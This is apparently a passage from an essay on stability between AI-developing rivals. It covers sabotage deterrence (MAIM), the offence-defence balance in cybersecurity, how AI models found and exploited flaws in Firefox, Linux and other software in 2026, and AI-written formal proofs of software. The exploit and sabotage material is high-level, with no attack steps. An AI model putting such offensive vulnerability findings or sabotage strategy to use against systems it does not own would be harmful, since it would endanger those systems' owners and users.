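Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a state could pass the point of no return in AI research without anyone outside noticing, whereas a grid failure would be obvious.

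It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. In the strategic exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which usually slowed both projects without stopping them. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage also loses about as much as one that suffers the sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid being sabotaged.

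Hendrycks and Khoja answer that current AI projects are very exposed because most laboratories have lax security and a powerful state could block their supply chains for months or years. They also say that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone permanently, because a state that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim. Slowing a rival down allows time to negotiate, but it does not justify the word "assured" in MAIM's name.

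The objection about escalation is harder to answer. The United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney conclude that the threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because it would make striking first the policy, when peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike.

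Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the situation is dangerous but blame the race to superintelligence, which they think would tempt states to attack even without a written doctrine. They also say that the comparison with nuclear retaliation does not apply, because sabotage works by stopping the project rather than punishing its owner, and so works even if the victim never learns who did it. That is a good answer on attribution, and a saboteur nobody can identify has less to fear from escalation. But the danger of the race does not show that planning for sabotage makes it safer. In the simplest game in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, each side's best choice is to sabotage the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse.

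Much of the disagreement depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate completely. In that case, resilience and promises not to attack look better than standing threats of sabotage. But if a small lead could turn into domination within months, a rival's perfectly secure data centre would be much more frightening.

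### When one side's security threatens the other

The idea that defences can be dangerous comes from the Cold War. Each superpower could destroy the other's cities even after suffering a first strike, a condition strategists called mutual vulnerability. A country with a reliable missile shield could have struck first and then shot down the missiles fired in return. Its rival would have had reason to build more missiles or to attack before the shield was ready. So in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues take the treaty as a model for leaving data centres unhardened.

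The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. According to Fearon, the withdrawal and Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's development of weapons that such defences cannot stop. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. So missile defence did not make Russia give up on retaliation, though the new weapons brought their own costs and dangers.

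The treaty left each side free to protect its means of retaliation, for example by hiding submarines, which makes it harder for the enemy to strike first. Protecting a city, by contrast, makes it easier for the side that protects it to strike first. This distinction is much less clear for software, because the same verified operating system could guard a command system that exists only to retaliate or the data centres of a state that is trying to dominate everyone else, and an outsider might not be able to tell which.

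In the model, one-sided security lowers the secure side's threshold. Suppose two rivals can hurt each other only through software, and one of them becomes invulnerable first. Its L drops from 200 to 0 because the other can no longer retaliate, and its threshold falls from 0.6 to 100/300, or 0.33. An attack with an even chance of success was worse than peace before, but it is now worth 150, which is better than peace. The weaker rival can work this out in advance, which gives it the motive for preventive attack that Powell describes.

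These numbers depend on software being the only way to retaliate. If the weaker rival also has missiles, verified software does not protect the stronger side from them, and L stays high. One-sided security is therefore most dangerous between autonomous systems with no other weapons, which are also the rivals that seem to need security most.

The danger largely disappears if both become secure together. If each has only a 5% chance of breaking into the other, attacking is worth 0.05 × 300, or 15, against 100 for peace, even if a failed attack carries no penalty, so neither side needs to be able to retaliate to deter the other. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes a similar hope, called "defensive stability", in which AI helps to build defences that make everyone less vulnerable. It suggests that competition over offensive weapons might come first and lay the foundation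 for a later turn to defensive ones.

Without retaliation, however, rivals depend entirely on their defences to deter attacks. With the prize of 30,000 considered earlier and no penalty for failure, an attack would be worthwhile if its chance of success exceeded about a third of one per cent, so defences that let through one attack in twenty would be far too weak. Rivals who give up the ability to punish each other therefore have the strongest case for demanding proof of security.

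*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state that wanted to stop a rival's project would have only missiles left to threaten it with. The paper calls this "a dangerously unstable situation". Joint security removes the reason to fight if each rival fears that the other will break into its systems, but if each fears what the other is building, it removes only the less violent ways to stop the project.

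### How a stronger party might reassure weaker ones

If one side is going to pull ahead anyway, it might try to reassure the others. Patell and Guest examine this option in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026). They take the United States as the stronger side and aim to benefit it by making a frightened adversary less likely to attack first.

A country may not keep its promises once AI has made it enormously richer and stronger. A penalty for breaking them that looks severe today may look trivial to it then. Its intentions may also change, either because new leaders have taken over or because power has changed the current ones. So an adversary can believe that the United States is sincere now and still fear what it will do later.

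Spending money to show goodwill does not help. Suppose the stronger side is certain to win, peace is worth 100 to it, and conquest is worth 300. If it spends 50 on a gesture first, peace is worth 50 and conquest 250, so conquest is still better by 200. An aggressive state would willingly spend the money to look peaceful until it was strong enough to attack. The penalty has to fall only on a state that breaks its promise, and with these numbers it has to be at least 200. Patell and Guest reach the same condition in a formal model, where an aggressive state keeps its word only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. They doubt that a bad reputation would be a large enough penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

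They therefore consider some stranger arrangements. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, with the host agreeing to seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Or it could arrange for power to its military data centres to shut off automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under that agreement, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

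Each of these could fail. An aggressive country might take its chips back by force. Weapons that only work in self-defence would reassure nobody unless they made up a large part of the arsenal, and both sides would try to fool them about who attacked whom. Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country's airspace, might be harder to fool. The automatic shut-off might activate by mistake, or an enemy might trigger it. Other countries would also have to check that no unrestricted weapons or AI systems existed elsewhere, which is a problem for treaty inspection.

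Some of these devices would need very secure software, since their owners could otherwise hack around the restrictions. A proof could be useful here, unusually, to show weaker rivals what the stronger system cannot do to them, rather than that it is safe from them.

Patell and Guest admit that their measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary who was sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. But real adversaries are probably unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and what it would do with it. They might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the measures would only have to restrain the United States until then. Several modest measures together, such as stronger congressional control over first strikes and AI models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty, might therefore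 be enough to make a preventive war look worse to them than waiting.

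## Whether attackers or defenders gain as AI improves

A rival that can neither recover from an attack nor retaliate depends on its software to keep attackers out. According to Premise 3, testing, patching and monitoring can never make the rival confident enough that its software will do so. This claim was hard to dispute when only people searched for flaws, because they missed so many. AI now finds flaws much faster, which might let a defender remove nearly all of them, but its rivals can also use AI to search the same software.

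### What the offence-defence balance measures

The offence-defence balance compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. If it takes $3 million of weapons to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easier, states feel more threatened by each other and have more reason to attack preventively. Jervis counted the advantage of striking first as part of the balance, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats it separately. Separating the two also makes sense for exploits, because a surprise attack could gain the attacker a lot even if the exploit was expensive to find.

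Many people assume that attackers have the advantage in computing, since they need only one way in. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds that exploiting an existing flaw usually takes less coordination than defending a whole system. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars seem to lean towards this view but have not reached a consensus.

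Rebecca Slayton is one dissenter. Her paper *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) works through the costs and benefits of Stuxnet and argues that the balance depends on an operation's value as well as its cost, and on how capable each side's organisations are. Attackers also lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment rather than information. Her policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) argues that both attack and defence get easier as an organisation becomes better at managing complex technology. On this view, two rivals could run identical software and still differ greatly in how secure they are.

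AI weakens this objection a little, because it can supply skills that an organisation lacks. But somebody still has to decide which machines to update first and notice when an update has failed, and a badly run company may do neither, even with an excellent model.

A shift towards defence can also make things worse. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, worse even than when attackers have a large one, because they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large. If rival AI systems now face a strong offensive advantage, they might have to pass through this worse stage before they become secure.

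### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both sides spend more. They compare the problem to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because an invader can go around it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first.

Their model of cyberattack has the same shape. A defender's software has N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, so on average it ends up with

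A × (N − D)/N

usable vulnerabilities. Suppose N is 10 and both sides find the same number. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable vulnerabilities on average. If each finds five, it has 2.5, which is the most it can get. If each finds nine, it is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it has none. At first the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. Later the defender has found nearly everything, and most of what the attacker finds no longer works.

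Better search tools have the same effect in the model as more spending by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automated searching to help attackers up to some point and defenders after it, but they did not claim to know where that point was. Their model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that results grow steadily with effort, and that nobody adds new flaws. Relaxing the first two assumptions doesn't change the basic pattern, and the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. The third matters more in practice, because the defender wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than its programmers create them.

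### Sparse or dense flaws

The model also doesn't specify how large N is, which security researchers have long disagreed about. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of them and a defender can hope to fix them all, but if they are dense, a defender can fix hundreds without much affecting an attacker's chance of finding another. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching did little to reduce the stock of vulnerabilities attackers had, because an attacker was unlikely to have found the same ones as a defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, he thought D was tiny compared with N.

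The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of N, the total number of flaws. Suppose two teams search a program separately and each finds 50 flaws. If 25 of these are the same, each team has apparently found half of the flaws, so there are about 100. If only one is the same, there are about 2,500. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

The evidence from before AI is mixed. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) examined seven and a half years of changes to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and traced reported vulnerabilities back to the version that introduced them. Of these vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the code when the period began. People reported fewer of these old vulnerabilities over time, as one would expect if the supply were running out, but the decline was slow, and the median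 one survived for at least 2.6 years.

The RAND study of zero-days, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, drew on a private collection of about 200 exploits. On average, an exploit and its vulnerability lasted almost seven years after discovery, and in a given year outsiders found only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a typical stockpile. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) examined records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. The difference may be partly due to what each study counted. People who collect exploits want flaws that nobody else will find, whereas many researchers were searching popular browsers at the same time.

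Either figure would worry a rival. Even at 20% a year, a competitor that found a useful flaw could expect to keep it for some time, and the victim would probably not find it by searching its own system.

AI has probably made rediscovery more common. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer who had a rough idea of an unpublished flaw and whose AI agents found it before the public patch was available. If rival models search in similar ways, a stockpile of exploits should lose its value faster than it did in 2017, which helps the defender. But faster rediscovery is dangerous when news of a flaw spreads before a fix is available.

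AI has also found bugs that earlier searches missed. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in programs that automated tools had been testing for years. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a later model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, so the bug was already there when Ozment and Schechter counted the system's vulnerabilities.

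### What AI found in 2026

The web browser Firefox is a good test case because it is one of the most heavily tested open-source programs (programs whose code anyone can read). *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to search it for vulnerabilities. The model found a serious memory error after twenty minutes. While the researchers were checking and submitting that error, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

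The model was much worse at attacking. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it turned two of the vulnerabilities into exploits. Both exploits worked only in a test version without the browser's sandbox, the layer that limits what an intruder can reach. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage but did not expect it to last long.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, according to Schneier on Security. The company considered the model too dangerous to release and gave it only to about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Nvidia and Cisco, according to Reevely's *Anthropic says its latest AI model has found thousands of security holes* (2026). By October an unreleased model had gone further. Anthropic's *Discovering and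 exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five complete attacks, including one that took over a Linux machine remotely without its user clicking on anything.

The restricted release tested an idea from Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They point out that falling costs let more people train a model of any given ability, but also let the biggest spenders train better ones. The leaders therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability first, which gives them time to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

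Defenders have found many vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic and outside firms checked 1,752 of those and found that over 90% were real.

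These numbers are strong evidence that well-tested software still has many flaws, but they do not prove that the supply is effectively unlimited. If later models search the same code just as hard and find fewer and fewer flaws, the supply is running out.

Most of the easiest flaws to detect make a program crash. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examined logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule its design depends on but often keeps running. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old code from four open-source projects, containing 21 bugs that had since become public. The model had to produce an input that gave different results in the old and repaired versions.

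The model found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code much as a person would, and eight by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. It found none with two methods that relied on more traditional tools, fuzzing (which runs a program on many generated inputs) and symbolic execution (which works out what inputs would send a program down each path).

When the researchers then told the model which rule each piece of code was supposed to obey, code review found 20 of the 21 bugs and informal proof found all of them. This should favour defenders, who know what their software is meant to do, while attackers have to work out the rules from the code. But the advantage may be shrinking. Without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by code review, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The sample is small, and a model might have read about some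 of the bugs in training. The researchers tried to check for this by asking about the bugs without showing the code.

A separate search of current software found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the compiler for the Rust programming language, a part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run, and Caliptra, a design for a security component inside chips. The last two are meant to protect the rest of the machine, so a rival could not safely assume that its security mechanisms had fewer flaws than the software they protect.

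### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes and installs a fix. When Anthropic (2026) announced a larger security programme in October, it admitted that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk of attack enough. CyberScoop quotes the company's explanation that people could not sort, report and repair the flaws fast enough. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts made the same complaint when Anthropic widened access to its models that month.

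Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In November, Google reported finding an AI tool designed to do this and generate exploits from the result (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). An attacker with such a tool can target victims that are slow to update without having to discover the flaw independently.

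New software adds to the backlog. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other computer systems through a standard Anthropic introduced only in 2024. At the time of the report, all five vulnerabilities the firm had publicly identified had fixes, but many of those it had disclosed privately did not.

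Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Google's analysts also found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine. Such flaws are among the most useful for disabling a rival, so delays in fixing them are especially harmful.

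Rival AI systems may be able to patch their own software much faster than the public does. A company that controls its own data centres can update them without waiting for millions of customers to act, and an autonomous system could write its own patches. But a hurried patch can break something else. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend that AI tools for writing patches automatically check that the flaw is gone and the program still works.

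### How many flaws a rival can tolerate

A made-up example shows how thorough a defender would have to be. Suppose a rival's software started with 100 flaws, each of which the attacker finds with chance 0.3. The defender has fixed each one with chance 0.95. The chance that the attacker has found a particular flaw and the defender has not fixed it is 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

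1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Fixing 95% of the flaws still leaves the attacker with a 78% chance of having a way in. The table shows some other cases.

| Situation | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 95% of 100 flaws fixed | 78% |
| 99% fixed | 26% |
| 99.9% fixed | 3% |
| 99.9% fixed, but the attacker finds each flaw with chance 0.9 | 9% |
| 99.9% fixed, but new code keeps two more flaws open at any time | 52% |
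| 99.9% fixed, but one fix in ten is not yet installed | 95% |
| 99.9% fixed, but there were 10,000 flaws to begin with | 95% |

The last four rows show why a high percentage fixed can be misleading. The danger depends on how many flaws remain open, and fixing 99.9% of 10,000 flaws still leaves ten. A defender that had fixed almost every flaw in its old code could still be in danger from last week's release, or from a single server that had missed some updates. The row for missing updates is too optimistic, because an attacker that can read the patches has a much higher chance than 0.3 of finding those flaws.

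All these figures assume that the attacker's chance of finding a flaw does not depend on which other flaws it has found or on whether the defender has found that flaw. The risk is lower if the flaws the defender missed are harder for the attacker to find too. If the attacker's chance of finding each of them is 0.03 instead of 0.3, the 78% falls to 14%. The risk is higher if the attacker searches in a way the defender never thought of.

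An attacker with a usable flaw may still fail, because many flaws do not lead to anything it wants. If only one in four would let it reach the systems that matter, the 78% falls to 31%. Independent layers of defence also help, as separate command systems do, and with three layers the 78% falls to about 47%. But Anthropic's attacks from October combined several steps, so the need to combine flaws is no longer the obstacle it was for Opus 4.6 in March.

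In the earlier model of an agreement, the stability threshold was a 0.6 chance of a successful attack. A 78% chance would be above it, while 47%, 31% or 3% would be below it, so on those numbers ordinary security could keep the agreement stable without proof. With a prize a hundred times larger, the threshold was about 0.01, and the defender in the example would have to fix about 99.97% of its flaws to get below that. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it is plausible where the prize is enormous and a failed attack does the attacker little harm.

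### Whether a defender could know

The example assumes the number of flaws is known, but it never is. A defender can count only the flaws it has found, and the premise is about how confident the defender can be that its system is secure.

Suppose a defender searches its software again with a model that has a 0.3 chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the model finds nothing. This would happen only 3% of the time if ten flaws remained, but about half the time if two remained. So one clean search is good evidence against ten flaws but poor evidence against two. Ten clean, independent searches would be much better evidence, since all ten would miss a single flaw only 3% of the time. But ten runs of the same model are not independent, because they may all miss the same flaws.

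Evidence that software is secure can quickly go out of date, as events in 2026 showed. If Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox in March until it found nothing more, its users might have thought the browser had almost no flaws left, but the next model helped Mozilla fix 271. A defender can therefore rely on a clean search only as far as it can be sure that no rival has a much better model, and the leading companies keep some of their best models private. A defender with the stronger model can repair its software before others catch up, but if an attacker has the stronger model, the defender's searches may find nothing right up to the attack.

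Rivals with similar models are in a better position, since each can find most of the vulnerabilities the other could exploit. Rivals with unequal models could try something like Schelling's shared vault, with the stronger one helping to secure the weaker one's software. The stronger rival would be reluctant to hand over its best model, which could also be used to attack. It could instead search for vulnerabilities itself and share the results, but the weaker rival would have to trust that it had shared all of them.

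## What a proof about software establishes

Premise 4 is that a proof can make a rival confident in a way that searching for flaws cannot. The logical case for this is old, but until 2026 proofs were so expensive that hardly anyone could use them.

### Proving a very small program

Suppose a program stores a list of n items in memory, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and should return item i when someone sends it the number i. A careless programmer might make it return item i if i ≤ n and report an error otherwise. If the list has five items, a request for item 5 passes this check, although the last item is number 4. The program then returns whatever comes after the list in memory, which might be a password.

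The specification could be that, for every list and every i, the program returns item i if i < n, reports an error otherwise, and never reads memory outside the list. To prove this, one works out what must be true at each step and whether the earlier steps guarantee it. When the program reads the item, i must be less than n, but the check guarantees only that i ≤ n. The proof therefore fails for i = n, which is the bug. If the programmer changes the check to i < n, the proof works for every list and every i, because the program reads inside the list when i < n and reads nothing otherwise.

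Testing can't do this. On a 64-bit computer i can take about 18 billion billion values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years for a list of just one length, so testers try a sample. The faulty program fails on only one value for each list, so random tests would almost certainly miss it, though a good tester would think of trying i = n. Real programs offer fewer hints about where to look, and one missing check of this kind can undermine a sound design. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that the cryptographic code that companies ship rarely resembles the clean algorithm in the published standard, because programmers have rewritten it for speed and for particular processors.

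To prove something about a program that repeats a step, the prover looks for a condition that is true before every repetition. Suppose a program adds up the list by keeping a running total and a counter k. The condition is that k is at most n and the total is the sum of the first k items. This is true at the start, when k and the total are both zero. If it is true before a repetition, it is still true afterwards, because the program has added exactly one more item. So it is true after any number of repetitions, and when k reaches n the total is the sum of the whole list.

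That argument has a gap, because a processor's numbers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a large enough total would come out wrong. A proof that used ordinary arithmetic would be about a slightly different program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had to allow for this when they used AI agents to copy parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean. Their copy of one short function uses versions of addition and subtraction that wrap round as the processor's do. They tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But the link between copy and original still depends on testing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers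 only its own model and specification.

People also make mistakes in long proofs. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into checking it, a reviewer found a critical gap, which took a year to repair. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq prevent such mistakes by requiring people to write every step, however trivial, in a formal language. A small program called the proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

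### Verification by hand

The best-known verified program is seL4, the operating-system kernel that Peterson and colleagues used as their example. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so anyone who takes it over controls the machine. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of code and a well-designed small kernel such as seL4 at about 10,000. seL4 can be so small because it leaves jobs like storing files and handling network traffic to ordinary programs. Each of these runs in its own compartment, and the kernel mainly keeps the compartments apart, except where the system's designer has allowed them to communicate.

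The proof connects an abstract model, which is a mathematical description of what the kernel may do, to the code that programmers wrote in the language C and to the binary, the instructions that the processor runs. One part of the proof shows that the C code never does anything the abstract model doesn't allow, and another part connects the C code to the binary.

Further theorems about the abstract model cover integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn data without permission. Integrity is easier to extend to the binary. If nothing the model allows would violate integrity, and the binary does only what the model allows, then the binary won't violate it either. This reasoning can fail for confidentiality if the model leaves some choices open. For example, if the model let the kernel answer a request with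 either 0 or 1, the C code could choose the answer according to a secret and so leak it without departing from the model. The model therefore has to rule out such choices. The theorems also assume a correctly configured system.

According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, most of them written by hand. The developers accept a change to the main version of the kernel only if the proofs still work or someone has updated them. This largely removes the danger that a new release will add flaws.

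The American military research agency DARPA tested seL4 against attack in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved much of its existing software into compartments on top of seL4 instead of rewriting everything. A red team, experts employed to attack the system, then received full control of one compartment, a Linux system that handled the camera. The team could not break out of the compartment or interfere with the flight.

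A more capable team might have succeeded, so this result would be weak evidence without the theorem. But the attack tested things the theorem assumes, such as the configuration and the hardware, so the two together are stronger evidence than either alone. Some of the security also comes from the design. Heiser cites a study of known critical Linux compromises, which found that moving to a small kernel would have prevented 29% of them completely and made another 55% less than critical. A rival could get those benefits from a small kernel with no proof, though it would then have to trust the kernel itself.

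A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into an insecure one. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the source code requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, and that this sort of effort limits how much software anyone verifies.

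### Verification by AI

In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this. Language models often produce confident nonsense, but this does little harm in a proof, because the checker rejects the nonsense and the model has to try again. Three projects in the autumn of 2026 largely confirmed the prediction.

The largest such project was by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Writing a specification for each library would have been slow, so the researchers adapted existing fuzzing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each test has an entry point that passes a generated input to the library and checks for a crash. The researchers turned each test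 into a theorem about every input below a certain size.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Rocq checked the proofs, and the project took a few weeks.

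The theorems are about a program running on a mathematical model of a machine with Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, which is simpler than the processors in most computers. The program does one thing at a time and has all its code in a single file. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs therefore don't cover problems that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when it loads other code as it starts, or when real hardware misbehaves.

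OpenNET reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was an overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, in which certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. These libraries were already being tested automatically, so this is good evidence that trying to prove every case finds bugs that sampling misses. Some of the theorems are therefore about repaired versions and don't protect anyone still running the old code.

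"Does not crash" is a much weaker property than those proved for seL4. A library that exited normally but returned the wrong answer to every request would have this property. The property is still valuable, because attackers often take over programs through memory errors. Claude also proved a stronger property of one component, that the code Linux uses for a common compression format follows the published standard.

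OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so relative to program size these proofs are several times longer than seL4's, even though they establish less. Proofs this long would have been impractical when people had to write them, but producing them now takes mostly computing time.

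Google DeepMind's project covered less code but proved much more about it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified parts of the messaging app Signal's main code library, working from the instructions that an ARM processor runs. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages (forward secrecy), and that a conversation can become private again after such a theft (post-compromise security). Cryptographers had long studied whether Signal's design had such properties, but the new proofs were the first to connect properties like these to the unmodified code of a widely used program.

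*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes a project that took four weeks. AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents then wrote the proofs and marked about 1% of the code for people to look at again, but found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers gave the system older versions of Signal with known flaws, it identified the flaws and could not complete the proof. This check is important because a badly written specification might have let the flawed versions pass.

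EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind verified a test program for conversations between two people, not the whole of Signal's library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the parts the proof leaves out.

RISC-V and ARM are both easier to model than x86, the processor family in most servers and desktop computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes two security firms' attempt to formally verify x86 programs. This is difficult partly because ordinary x86 programs use highly optimised routines. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor they chose, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps in a simple RISC-V version.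 The firms started in mid-September and by the end of October had a proof about an x86 program running under Linux, from start to exit.

This proof is more useful as a demonstration than as protection. It assumes one particular processor model and no outside interference, and it allows the program to crash during startup. But it removes one reason to think the autumn's results would stay limited to simple machines.

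| Project | Program | Length of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (first proof, 2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | 239 test programs | about 180 million lines | a few weeks |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | one Signal test program | about 6.5 million lines | four weeks |

The times in the table are not strictly comparable, because person-years measure labour, whereas the later figures are calendar time, during which many AI agents could work at once. A proof in pure mathematics gives a rough idea of the computing cost. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and the agents produced about six billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models generate) while writing it. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost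 $150,000, roughly as much as employing one expert for a year. Even if the true figure were several times higher, a company or state worried about its survival could easily afford it.

### Evidence that a rival can check

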